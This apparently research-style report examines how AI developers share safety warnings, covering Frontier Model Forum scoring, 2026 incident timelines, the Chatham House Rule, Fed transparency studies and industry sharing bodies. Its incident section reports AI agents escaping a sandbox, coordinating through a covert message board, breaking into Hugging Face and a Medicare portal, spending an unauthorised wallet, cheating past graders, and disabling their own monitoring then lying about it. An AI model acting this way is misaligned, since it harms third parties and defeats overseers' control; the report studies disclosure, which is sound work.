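Anthropic and OpenAI passed all four tests. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft passed all but the one on government. No company outside the FMF passed more than two. Every company passed the third test because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that later became CAISI.

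These scores are weaker evidence of sharing than they look. Amazon received one point for sharing with other companies because it belonged to the FMF, and another because the FMF shares information on risks. The researchers found no specific notice that Amazon had sent. A company could therefore earn half of the available points for sharing by joining the FMF, without sharing any information itself. The researchers also collected their evidence before the agreement existed.

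FMF members also scored higher across all 30 indicators, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The two points for FMF membership are worth under 7 percentage points, so they cannot explain most of that gap. Something else distinguishes the members, perhaps their size or how much they publish, but the comparison cannot show that FMF membership made them better.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the promises 12 companies make in their safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, supported each score with quotations. One criterion covers sharing information with other companies and with government.

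Anthropic and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% on it. Anthropic had promised to tell bodies such as AI safety institutes and the FMF about potential weapons-related capabilities of concern. The FMF has given no example of this kind of disclosure. Amazon scored 75% for committing to share "threat patterns and indicators" and its responses to them through the FMF. Google DeepMind scored 50%. OpenAI scored 10% because it mentioned working with government and industry without specifying what it would share. Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less.

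OpenAI therefore earned full marks for sharing from one group and almost none from the other. Both scores can be right, because the first group gave credit for visible arrangements, such as OpenAI's agreement to let a government institute test its models, and the second for specific promises in a single document. A company might share much more or much less than it promises, and the SaferAI researchers warn that written commitments may not match practice.

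Companies also revise their frameworks. Anthropic issued a new version of its own while the SaferAI researchers were still writing, and xAI replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it "may" do so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers, including four FMF members, had published fuller frameworks but that these had "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. None of these assessments measures whether one company passed a warning to another, and outsiders cannot measure this until the FMF or its members publish data on it.

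### The argument over narrow scope

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argues that its channel works because its scope is narrow. A short list of subjects, it says, brings together the teams who build defences against those dangers and lets them exchange the information they need. In its view, a vague mandate leaves participants with too many reports that lack context, and important information goes unused because nobody has the job of acting on it. The FMF adds that existing channels, designed for AI more generally, handle its subjects badly.

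Much of this is persuasive. A biological weapons specialist at one company has good reason to read a notice from a counterpart at another, but would soon stop if most notices concerned billing fraud. It also makes sense for the companies with the most capable models to go first.

Critics object mainly to who is left out and to how little a company has to do after receiving a warning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release and has personal contacts at others, gets uneven results when it reports a jailbreak. The companies listen, but they dispute how serious the flaw is, decide alone when to fix it and give no guarantee that they will. As far as outsiders can tell, the FMF's agreement does not oblige a member to act on a warning, so one from a fellow member might meet the same response. A common severity scale would help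 with the disputes but would not set a deadline for fixing flaws.

The White House study recommends that companies report on how they have kept their public promises, for instance six months after making them, in a form that others can check. This applies to the FMF as much as to its members. The FMF made its promise in 2023 and has since published a few paragraphs about what members have shared through the channel.

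The FMF's argument for keeping the channel narrow explains why members should not use it for every kind of AI harm. It does much less to explain why a developer with a dangerous model and weak safeguards should be left out, or why the public should not know how quickly warnings reach members. Trust is the best reason for keeping the group small, since a company such as xAI might use the information to catch up without contributing much. But the FMF has said since February that it wants other developers to take part, so it evidently thinks this risk is manageable.

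## How did news of the AI incidents of 2026 travel?

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) does not publish how long its members' warnings take to arrive, but several AI incidents in 2026 left dated public records of who heard about them, when and how. In most cases, the company responsible either contacted the victim directly or announced the incident publicly on its website. No notice sent through the FMF or any other closed-door forum has become public for any of these incidents. The FMF keeps its exchanges confidential, so its members could still have shared warnings privately.

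### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers to download. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack at the time. According to its technical report on the incident, the test was ExploitGym, in which AI agents have to find and exploit software flaws, and the company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got online by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog package store that they could use to fetch software. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and got in with the help of login credentials its users had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code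 repositories.

The first signs had appeared two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file it could not access. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board where they exchanged requests, commands and credentials. On 26 May agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed activity on the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

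Artifactory crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI shut down that copy, reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. A day later agents were online again, and they went on to exploit a separate, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time. The people best placed to warn other labs therefore did not know in June what to warn them about.

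Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. It blamed an autonomous AI agent system but did not know which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI's responders to re-examine the ExploitGym agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its connection to the intrusion on 21 July.

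Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that Anthropic and Meta both announced, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

### The Australian Medicare portal

About three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into an Australian government system. It first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the server behind a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent read patient records.

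Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened after the breach, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The breach occurred early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

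OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days because it uses the American date for one event and the Australian date for the other. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, then at least 29 more to tell the agency. The second delay is harder to excuse. The flaw was still there in mid-September, so anyone else who found it that summer could have used it too.

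OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It also had a much better way to reach the government than a public inbox. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that acting prime minister Richard Marles met OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. Services Australia was also slow to respond. The email offered its security teams a briefing, but the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days later.

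Even so, the email partly worked. By 14 September, three days after staff first read it, the agency was already working to repair and harden the system. The politicians, who were not responsible for fixing the server, heard later.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare breach public on 24 September and described it in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). OpenAI published an apology four days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company promised to work with Australia on practical ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents.

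### The cases on OpenAI's disclosure page

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up a public page for cases of misbehaviour by its models. On 16 September it published six reports under a new disclosure framework, which covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

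By 16 October the page held 19 cases, most of them from May or June, with the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four newest additions all happened in June, but OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

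Some of these reports describe root causes that could be useful to other developers. In the hospital case, an automated grader, a model that scores another model's work, marked some of the offending answers correct. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had argued in September that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. Any lab that trains its models with automated graders could have the same problem.

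OpenAI reported two more cases on 20 October. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. The first case dated from 3 October, and OpenAI found the second on 6 October. The company had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

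### The weaknesses in cryptography

News about encryption took the most secretive route. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how quickly they told the government.

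Outsiders learned of the findings in stages. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft as well as the two labs, backed the call in a joint statement. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the danger was, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged. An announcement from Anthropic two days earlier added to the confusion. It described a different finding, a theoretical attack on the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies and the government coordinated their statements on 5 December to calm people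 down.

### Delays and routes

The table lists the first outsiders known to have received each piece of news. If a company is not known to have told anyone privately, the table lists the readers of its website.

| Case | Event | Company found it | First outsider told, and route | Event to notice | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in JFrog's Artifactory | 26 June | 5 July | JFrog, directly, 6 July | 10 days | By 26 August |
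| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, directly, 20 July | 9 days | 16 July (victim), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic and Meta break-ins | During tests before release | – | – | – | In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, public inbox, 10 September | 83 days | 24 September |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Readers of OpenAI's website, mid-October | About 16 weeks | Mid-October |
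| Weakened monitoring | 3 and 6 October | 6 October (second case) | Readers of OpenAI's website, 20 October | 14–17 days | 20 October |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Not applicable; the flaws always existed | "Recent months" | US government, in confidence | Withheld | 2 December (NSA), 5 December (companies) |

The delays appear to shrink from months in the summer to about two weeks in October. Some of the decrease is probably real, because OpenAI says it extended its misalignment monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. But any October case that OpenAI had published by 20 October must have had a short delay. An October incident that the company did not notice until the following spring would not be in the table.

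OpenAI's speed in telling others also varied with the kind of news. It reported JFrog's flaw a day after finding the damage, and it told Hugging Face about its role in the break-in on the day it made the connection. The Australian agency waited at least 29 days to hear about the Medicare breach. This partly fits the expectation that companies share news of other people's flaws more readily than news of their own accidents, but the Hugging Face break-in was also OpenAI's own accident, and a very embarrassing one. Unlike the Australian agency, Hugging Face already knew about the attack, had announced it and was looking for the culprit. OpenAI also needed JFrog to supply a patch. Three notices from one company are too few to show which reason mattered most.

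### Did other labs have a warning?

There is no sign that any rival was warned privately before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. OpenAI's account of its initial response names Hugging Face, JFrog, the security company CrowdStrike, and METR and Redwood Research, which both reviewed the models' behaviour. It names no other AI lab. FMF members may still have heard something through the private channel, but OpenAI could have told them little about the break-in before 20 July because it did not know that its own models were responsible.

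OpenAI could have given other labs a more limited warning. By 6 July it knew that agents in a hacking test had taken over a widely useful piece of software inside its research network. It also knew that the agents had used the software as a message board, because its on-call staff had made that connection on 27 June. A short notice advising other labs to check what software their own sandboxed agents could reach would have taken little effort and revealed nothing about OpenAI's products. Other developers could also run the same kind of test, since a paper describing ExploitGym had come out on 11 May (Willison, 2026).

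Whether such a notice would have helped Anthropic or Meta depends on when their models broke into real systems. If the break-ins came before July, only a warning in the spring would have prevented them, and at that point OpenAI's security leaders did not understand the problem. If they came after 21 July, both companies already had the warning, as did everyone else. Anthropic or Meta may also have found its own case first and kept it from OpenAI. The order matters because two labs that both knew about break-ins in June and did not tell each other would be a much clearer failure of sharing than one lab that did not understand what it was seeing.

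The cryptography case is different because each lab made its discovery separately. A private warning from one to the other would not have prevented any harm, and might have spread dangerous knowledge to more people. The companies were evidently in contact by the time they wrote a joint statement, but neither has said whether they first shared their findings directly, through a forum or through the government. The only route they have described is the one to Washington, although both belong to the FMF and a model's ability to break encryption seems to fit its category of capabilities of concern.

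### Did later incidents repeat earlier ones?

In several of OpenAI's cases, an agent that could not finish a task by permitted means found something unprotected and used it. On 13 May an agent searching for a missing file used a Hugging Face login token that was already exposed on the internet. On 26 May other agents used six such tokens to create a repository on the site. In June a model spent money from the exposed wallet, and another exploited the Medicare portal. In July, agents got into Hugging Face with the help of 14 exposed credentials. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity led to the July attack, but the incidents are similar enough that a proper investigation in May might have prompted better controls before July.

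OpenAI therefore had trouble learning from its own incidents, even before the question of telling competitors arose. For about two months, its agents passed useful discoveries to one another more effectively than its staff did. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used them to regain administrator access. Meanwhile, the team that had noticed the message board in May and the leaders who handled incidents in July did not have the same information. A closed-door forum cannot make up for this, because its members can pass on only what the right people inside each company already know.

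In the October cases, agents interfered with OpenAI's own monitoring rather than breaking into outside servers. By then OpenAI had stopped models from reaching the live internet during training and evaluation, a change it attributed to the hospital case and other incidents. It is impossible to tell whether the published reports helped other developers avoid similar break-ins, because developers who avoided one had no incident to report.

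Early sharing might do more good in cases of weakened monitoring. OpenAI says it does not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour, and it is building tests to find out whether its models tend to evade oversight. If other labs ran the same tests, they could soon tell whether the problem was peculiar to OpenAI's training. The report was public within 17 days, so a private channel would have helped labs check their own agents only if it had brought the news sooner or in more detail.

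### What did publication achieve that private notice had not?

Hugging Face's public post on 16 July probably helped to identify the attacker. Without it, OpenAI might have treated the exposed credentials it found on 20 July as a routine leak. However, the two companies matched the credentials and the server address in a private exchange, and OpenAI would probably have contacted Hugging Face even without the post. A closed forum of AI labs such as the FMF would have been a poor substitute for either the post or the exchange, because Hugging Face is not a member.

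OpenAI's announcement had wider effects. The Anthropic and Meta disclosures came after it, and the publicity probably prompted at least some of the searching or candour behind them. The Medicare case had a similar effect on a smaller scale. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Anthropic said it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). That was a useful check, and both the question and the answer were public.

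Publicity also changed how OpenAI dealt with Australia. The agency had known about the breach for almost two weeks before Albanese announced it, and its technical staff had used that time to repair what they could. The apology, the government taskforce and the parliamentary questions all followed the announcement. Documents the minister tabled in November confirm that the news took nine days to get from the public inbox to the Prime Minister's office. They also show that government staff worried the company might announce the breach before officials were ready, so the prospect of publication put pressure on the government too.

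Publishing everything at once would have been reckless in the cryptography case, because a description of the method could have served as instructions for an attack. The private stage gave officials time to prepare a warning that left the method out. But the warning was useful only once it was public, because companies everywhere have to replace the vulnerable encryption in their own systems. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which had known about the problem longest, don't expect to finish replacing theirs until the first half of 2027.

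## What do meetings under the Chatham House Rule pass on?

Under the Chatham House Rule, guests may put a warning they hear into a memo, publish it or take it to a regulator, as long as they don't identify the speaker or the other guests. A conversation at a private workshop leaves almost no records, whereas the incidents of 2026 left emails, web pages and server logs that let outsiders later work out who had told whom.

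Chatham House normally holds its own events on the record and invokes the Rule only occasionally. Other hosts have their own versions. *The Chatham House Rule*, from the Estonian defence institute ICDS, keeps the older condition that participants may not even say the information came from the meeting. A guest used to the current wording, which omits that condition, could easily break the ICDS version by accident.

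A listener can repeat a researcher's opinion that companies release models too quickly, losing only the credibility the researcher's name would have added. But if the researcher describes how their own company's latest model behaved in a test, the details of the model and the test may be enough to identify the company. A listener who follows the Rule then has to leave out those details, even though another engineer would need them.

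### From a remark at dinner to a change in a model

Suppose a researcher mentions over dinner that their lab's newest model scored much lower on a test for dangerous biological knowledge when it could detect that it was being tested. If an engineer from a rival lab is at the table, the remark would matter to them, because their own lab's reassuring test results might be wrong for the same reason.

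An engineer who hears about another lab's finding at a dinner under the Chatham House Rule first has to get the remark right, usually without slides. "Much lower" could mean a few points or the difference between a dangerous score and a safe one. The engineer can then tell the testing team about the finding but not which lab made it. The team will want to know how good that lab's tests are, which model it used and how it established what the model could tell. The engineer may know some of the answers but be unable to give them without identifying the speaker. Whoever decides how the team spends its week then has to weigh a second-hand claim from an unknown source against problems the team has measured itself.

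The engineer could go back to the researcher, since the Rule does not stop them from talking again. But they would be employees of competing companies exchanging test results, and their lawyers would have a say in that. According to *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. If both labs belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the researcher's lab could send a notice under the members' agreement. A good notice would answer most of the team's questions, and the team would have learned from the dinner only that there was something to ask about.

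A lab that hears about a problem in a rival's model, but not who reported it or how they tested for it, has to test its own model from scratch. If it finds the same problem, it no longer matters who made the original remark. If it finds nothing, it cannot tell whether its model is free of the problem or its test differs from the original. Even after a clear result, someone with authority over the model's release has to accept that the lab's earlier tests were unreliable and pay for new ones.

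A remark at a closed-door meeting is most useful when listeners can easily check it themselves. For example, advice to test whether a model recognises when it is being evaluated is good whoever gives it. A score or a method is much less useful without a source.

Unattributed claims can also look better supported than they are. If three guests separately repeat the remark to the same official, the official may count three sources. The guests could avoid this by mentioning the meeting where they all heard it, but the ICDS version of the rule doesn't allow that.

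### Does privacy make people franker?

The case for the Rule depends on people saying more when outsiders cannot quote them. The best test comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones.

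The change came as a surprise and was not meant to alter how members talked, so researchers could compare the same people before and after. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, modelled whether committee members who care what outsiders think of their ability would voice dissent less often in public. They then used the transcripts of 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 to see how often members had disagreed with Greenspan's proposals. Members became less willing to disagree once they knew that outsiders would read what they said. An earlier version of the study (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) found this effect for both interest rates and the "bias", the committee's signal about its likely next move.

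*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) used the same data to count disagreements. Voting members voiced 48 in the four years before 1993 and 27 in the four years after, although they had almost the same number of opportunities (325 and 320). Formal votes against the chair fell from 35 to 13. An easier period for policy does not seem to explain the drop, because the committee changed interest rates ten times in the later years and five times in the earlier ones.

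Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for benefits as well as costs. They expected publication to make members conform, but also to make them prepare so as not to look ignorant in a public record. They followed the 19 people who were members when the news broke and analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. Members prepare for the discussion of the economy weeks ahead, while the discussion of policy is more spontaneous because they have to respond to the chair's proposal. The table gives the average changes per member after October 1993.

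| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | About +10% (weak evidence) | +30% |
| Statements | No clear change | −16% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +45% |

Members spoke at greater length, used more data, and asked one another fewer questions. Some of the drop in questions may be due to editing, because staff lightly edited the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interruptions. Other things also changed in those years, including the economy.

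To get round this, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans in the same meetings. Publicity should affect newcomers more, because they have more of a reputation to make, and it did. Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years in the Federal Reserve, newcomers cited more numbers and raised a wider range of topics when discussing the economy. In the policy discussion, they asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower agenda and became less likely to disagree with Greenspan.

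To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much the topics each member raised reappeared in what others said later. By this measure, newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially on Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. This is reasonable evidence that other members found the newcomers worth listening to, though it cannot show that the newcomers were right.

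A more recent study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), tried to answer that question using 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Governors' rate of disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points from 29%, and presidents' rate fell by about 4 points. Iaryczower and colleagues then estimated how often members recommended the right policy. They found that publicity improved recommendations overall, though it helped in recessions and did harm in booms. Members who wanted to look competent and unbiased held back their usual leanings, and this mostly outweighed the distortions from publicity. These estimates are less certain than the count of disagreements because the right policy had to be inferred with a model.

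Some of the lost candour probably moved into private talks before the meeting. Greenspan had predicted in 1993 that members would settle matters one to one beforehand. Swank and colleagues quote Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, who described the board's own gathering the day before as "a much truer give-and-take". Meyer arrived after the change, so this does not prove that the transcripts caused these gatherings. The regional presidents did not attend them, and Hansen and colleagues got stronger results for the presidents alone, so private talks in Washington cannot account for all of the change.

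### How far this applies to rival labs

The committee's members had a common task and sold nothing to the public. They feared embarrassment in front of outsiders, which secrecy could prevent. At an AI workshop, the people a speaker most wants to keep information from may be other participants. The Rule keeps a company's name out of the newspapers, but a competitor's engineer at the workshop can still learn that the company's safeguards failed and is free to use that information.

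The Fed evidence is a better guide to what individuals will say than to what companies will authorise their staff to disclose. A junior researcher who thinks their employer is taking too many risks is in much the same position as a new committee member, with a reputation to build and a superior who may disagree. Privacy should help such a person to speak, and the Fed results suggest that it matters most early in a career.

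The gain in preparation matters too. A speaker at an unrecorded dinner can be vague or mistaken with little consequence, since nobody will compare the claim with what happened later. For a technical warning, accuracy matters more than willingness to disagree. A forum could try to preserve some of both by keeping a record and releasing it after a delay. Fed members still voiced more than half as many disagreements as before when they knew that transcripts would come out in five years. Five years is far too long for a warning about a current model, but a forum could send urgent warnings by another route and use the delayed record to hold speakers accountable for what they said.

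### What private meetings on AI have published

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists, many of them from China and the West. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings, in Oxford (2023), Beijing and Venice (2024) and Shanghai (2025), each with a published statement. This is almost the reverse of the Chatham House Rule, because the organisers name the people who signed the statement, but the discussion stays private.

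In Beijing, the scientists called for red lines that AI development should never cross (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024)). Six months later, they spent three days in Venice discussing how to enforce those red lines. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, took part with governance specialists, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*.

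The Venice statement, in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their national authorities that their systems do not cross red lines such as deceiving their creators or copying themselves without human help. It also called for incident reporting and contingency plans. These are clear policy proposals, but they describe no particular flaw, so a developer could not have used them to fix a model.

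The idea of red lines spread afterwards. Campaigners launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly in 2025, and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa raised the subject in an opening address there, as Communications of the ACM reported. In September 2026, AI Safety Connect and two other groups referred to that call in their *Statement on RSI 2026* and urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. The dialogues may have helped make the idea respectable, but there is no clear evidence that they caused any of this.

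Governments have done less. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a 2026 UN dialogue where the United States took part only at working level and gave a speech emphasising adoption and economic growth.

Singapore's meetings produced research priorities, which researchers could use more directly. The first meeting, in 2025, led to a set shared by over 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The next edition, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), names its contributors and covers subjects such as assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems and building secure facilities for testing them. A laboratory can use these priorities to choose its next project, regardless of who proposed each one.

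A published statement hides disagreement even when it names everyone who signed. After correcting an error in the original figures, Meade (2005) found in *The FOMC* that voting members at the Fed voiced disagreement on interest rates 11.8% of the time but voted against the chair only 7.5% of the time. Members without a vote disagreed 19.3% of the time. Readers of a consensus statement on AI cannot tell who attended and refused to sign, who declined to come, or who was never invited.

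Brookings reports that the UN dialogue in 2026, a more open process, drew over 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most of the others put safety first. A small private meeting could have reached a consensus without anyone noticing that difference, depending on who was invited. However, a process that large and open is a poor setting for a frank conversation between a Chinese scientist and an American one.

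### What lab staff say off the record

Just Security reports that in off-the-record settings, employees of some leading AI developers often cite their in-house lawyers' worries about antitrust law as a central reason companies do not cooperate more on safety. Private meetings are well suited to sharing this kind of information because explaining how companies behave requires no technical detail.

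It is still hard to know how much weight to give the employees' account. The article does not say which companies they work for or how many people gave this account, and two colleagues at one lab would be much weaker evidence than 30 people across five labs. Readers also cannot ask the lawyers whether they refused. An engineer who would rather not help a competitor could blame the legal department, and the article also lists competitive pressure and personal rivalries as possible limits on cooperation. Its authors helped to shape a bill that would give companies antitrust protection, so they have an interest in the legal explanation.

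Meserole raised the same legal worry publicly in sworn testimony about distillation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also called publicly for government action on the problem. The private remarks add that these worries affect the daily decisions of staff as well as the companies' lobbying. Without the public testimony, the private remarks would be little more reliable than rumour.

People can share some frank opinions without a closed meeting. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies issued a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress. Signing alongside more than a thousand others probably made this easier. Being one of many would not protect an employee who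 revealed their own lab's test results, because few people would have seen them and the employer could soon guess the source.

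## Have sharing bodies worked in other industries?

Banks, airlines and nuclear power companies all share safety information through standing bodies, and the airlines' system has run since 1976. These bodies have passed on a great deal of information, and both flying and nuclear power became much safer over the same period. It is much harder to show that the sharing caused the improvement, because industries often set up such a body after a disaster, when regulators and insurers are demanding other changes too. Once every company has joined, there are also no outside companies to compare them with.

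### How a warning travels between banks

Financial companies share warnings through their own ISAC, FS-ISAC. Under its *Operating Rules*, a member that has suffered an attack can send a report through a web application, by email or directly to the centre's analysts. Software confirms who sent it and extracts the indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the address the attack came from or the fingerprint of a malicious file. The centre checks these traces against earlier reports and outside databases, and its analysts turn the submission into an alert. Members receive the alert without the sender's name unless the sender agrees to be named. They can also subscribe to a feed that their computers read directly, so a bank could block a hostile address before anyone has opened the alert.

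Some of the rules deal with problems AI developers also face. Members may not discuss prices, sales terms or business plans, and each must decide independently how to respond to a warning. Unlabeled information counts as TLP:AMBER, so forgetting a label leads to too little sharing rather than too much. CISA's guidance on spoken remarks has the opposite default.

The centre can still spot free-riders, because it knows who sent each report even when other members do not. It also considers how much a person has shared when it chooses people for the committees that set each region's threat level. News copied from the internet does not count as a submission unless the member can connect it to something that happened at its own firm.

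FS-ISAC, the financial industry's information-sharing centre, bars supervisors from its members' channels, although authorised staff may join to protect a regulator's own systems. It gives information to government agencies only with the sender's permission. Central banks and regulators have a separate forum, and its *CERES Operating Rules* also let them submit reports anonymously. American banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only critical warnings and stay off the members' platforms. AI developers could offer the same option to smaller companies, which would then hear about urgent dangers without seeing everything the leading labs share with one another.

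None of this shows that members suffer fewer break-ins. The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?*, in which Wattal and colleagues followed more than 3,000 US hospitals from 2010 to 2015. They estimated that joining a health information exchange, a network for sharing patients' records, cut the likelihood of a data breach by 35%. The reduction was larger in states with laws on the security of these exchanges. Hospitals that joined also adopted more security software, whereas the model by Gordon and colleagues predicts that firms spend less on security when others help them. But the hospitals were exchanging medical records, not warnings about attacks, so the study is weak evidence about ISACs. The reduction may only reflect organisations taking more care once they connect their systems to other people's.

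Indicators of compromise are also easier to share than most of what AI developers know. A hostile address means the same thing to every bank, and computers can block it automatically. A jailbreak has to be tried against each model, and someone has to judge whether the answers are dangerous. In 2025, *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a paper from the technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, argued that existing centres already handle AI threats and that a new one would duplicate their work. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the argument is reasonable when the threat is criminals using AI to write phishing emails. It is less convincing for a flaw inside a model, which only the developer can fix.

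### The US government's automated programme

In 2016, following a federal law on cyber information sharing, the government started Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that lets companies and agencies exchange indicators of compromise and defensive measures in real time. Its history is unusually easy to follow because the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, has to review it regularly. The figures below come from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

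| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Half the participants left in 2021, but the volume of shared items fell by only about 18%. In 2022 one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped contributing, and the volume dropped by more than 90%. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agency withdrew over unspecified security concerns and that the inspector general blamed the wider loss of participants partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping them. When the volume recovered in 2024, most of the items came from one private security platform, which joined in March and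 provided 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one.

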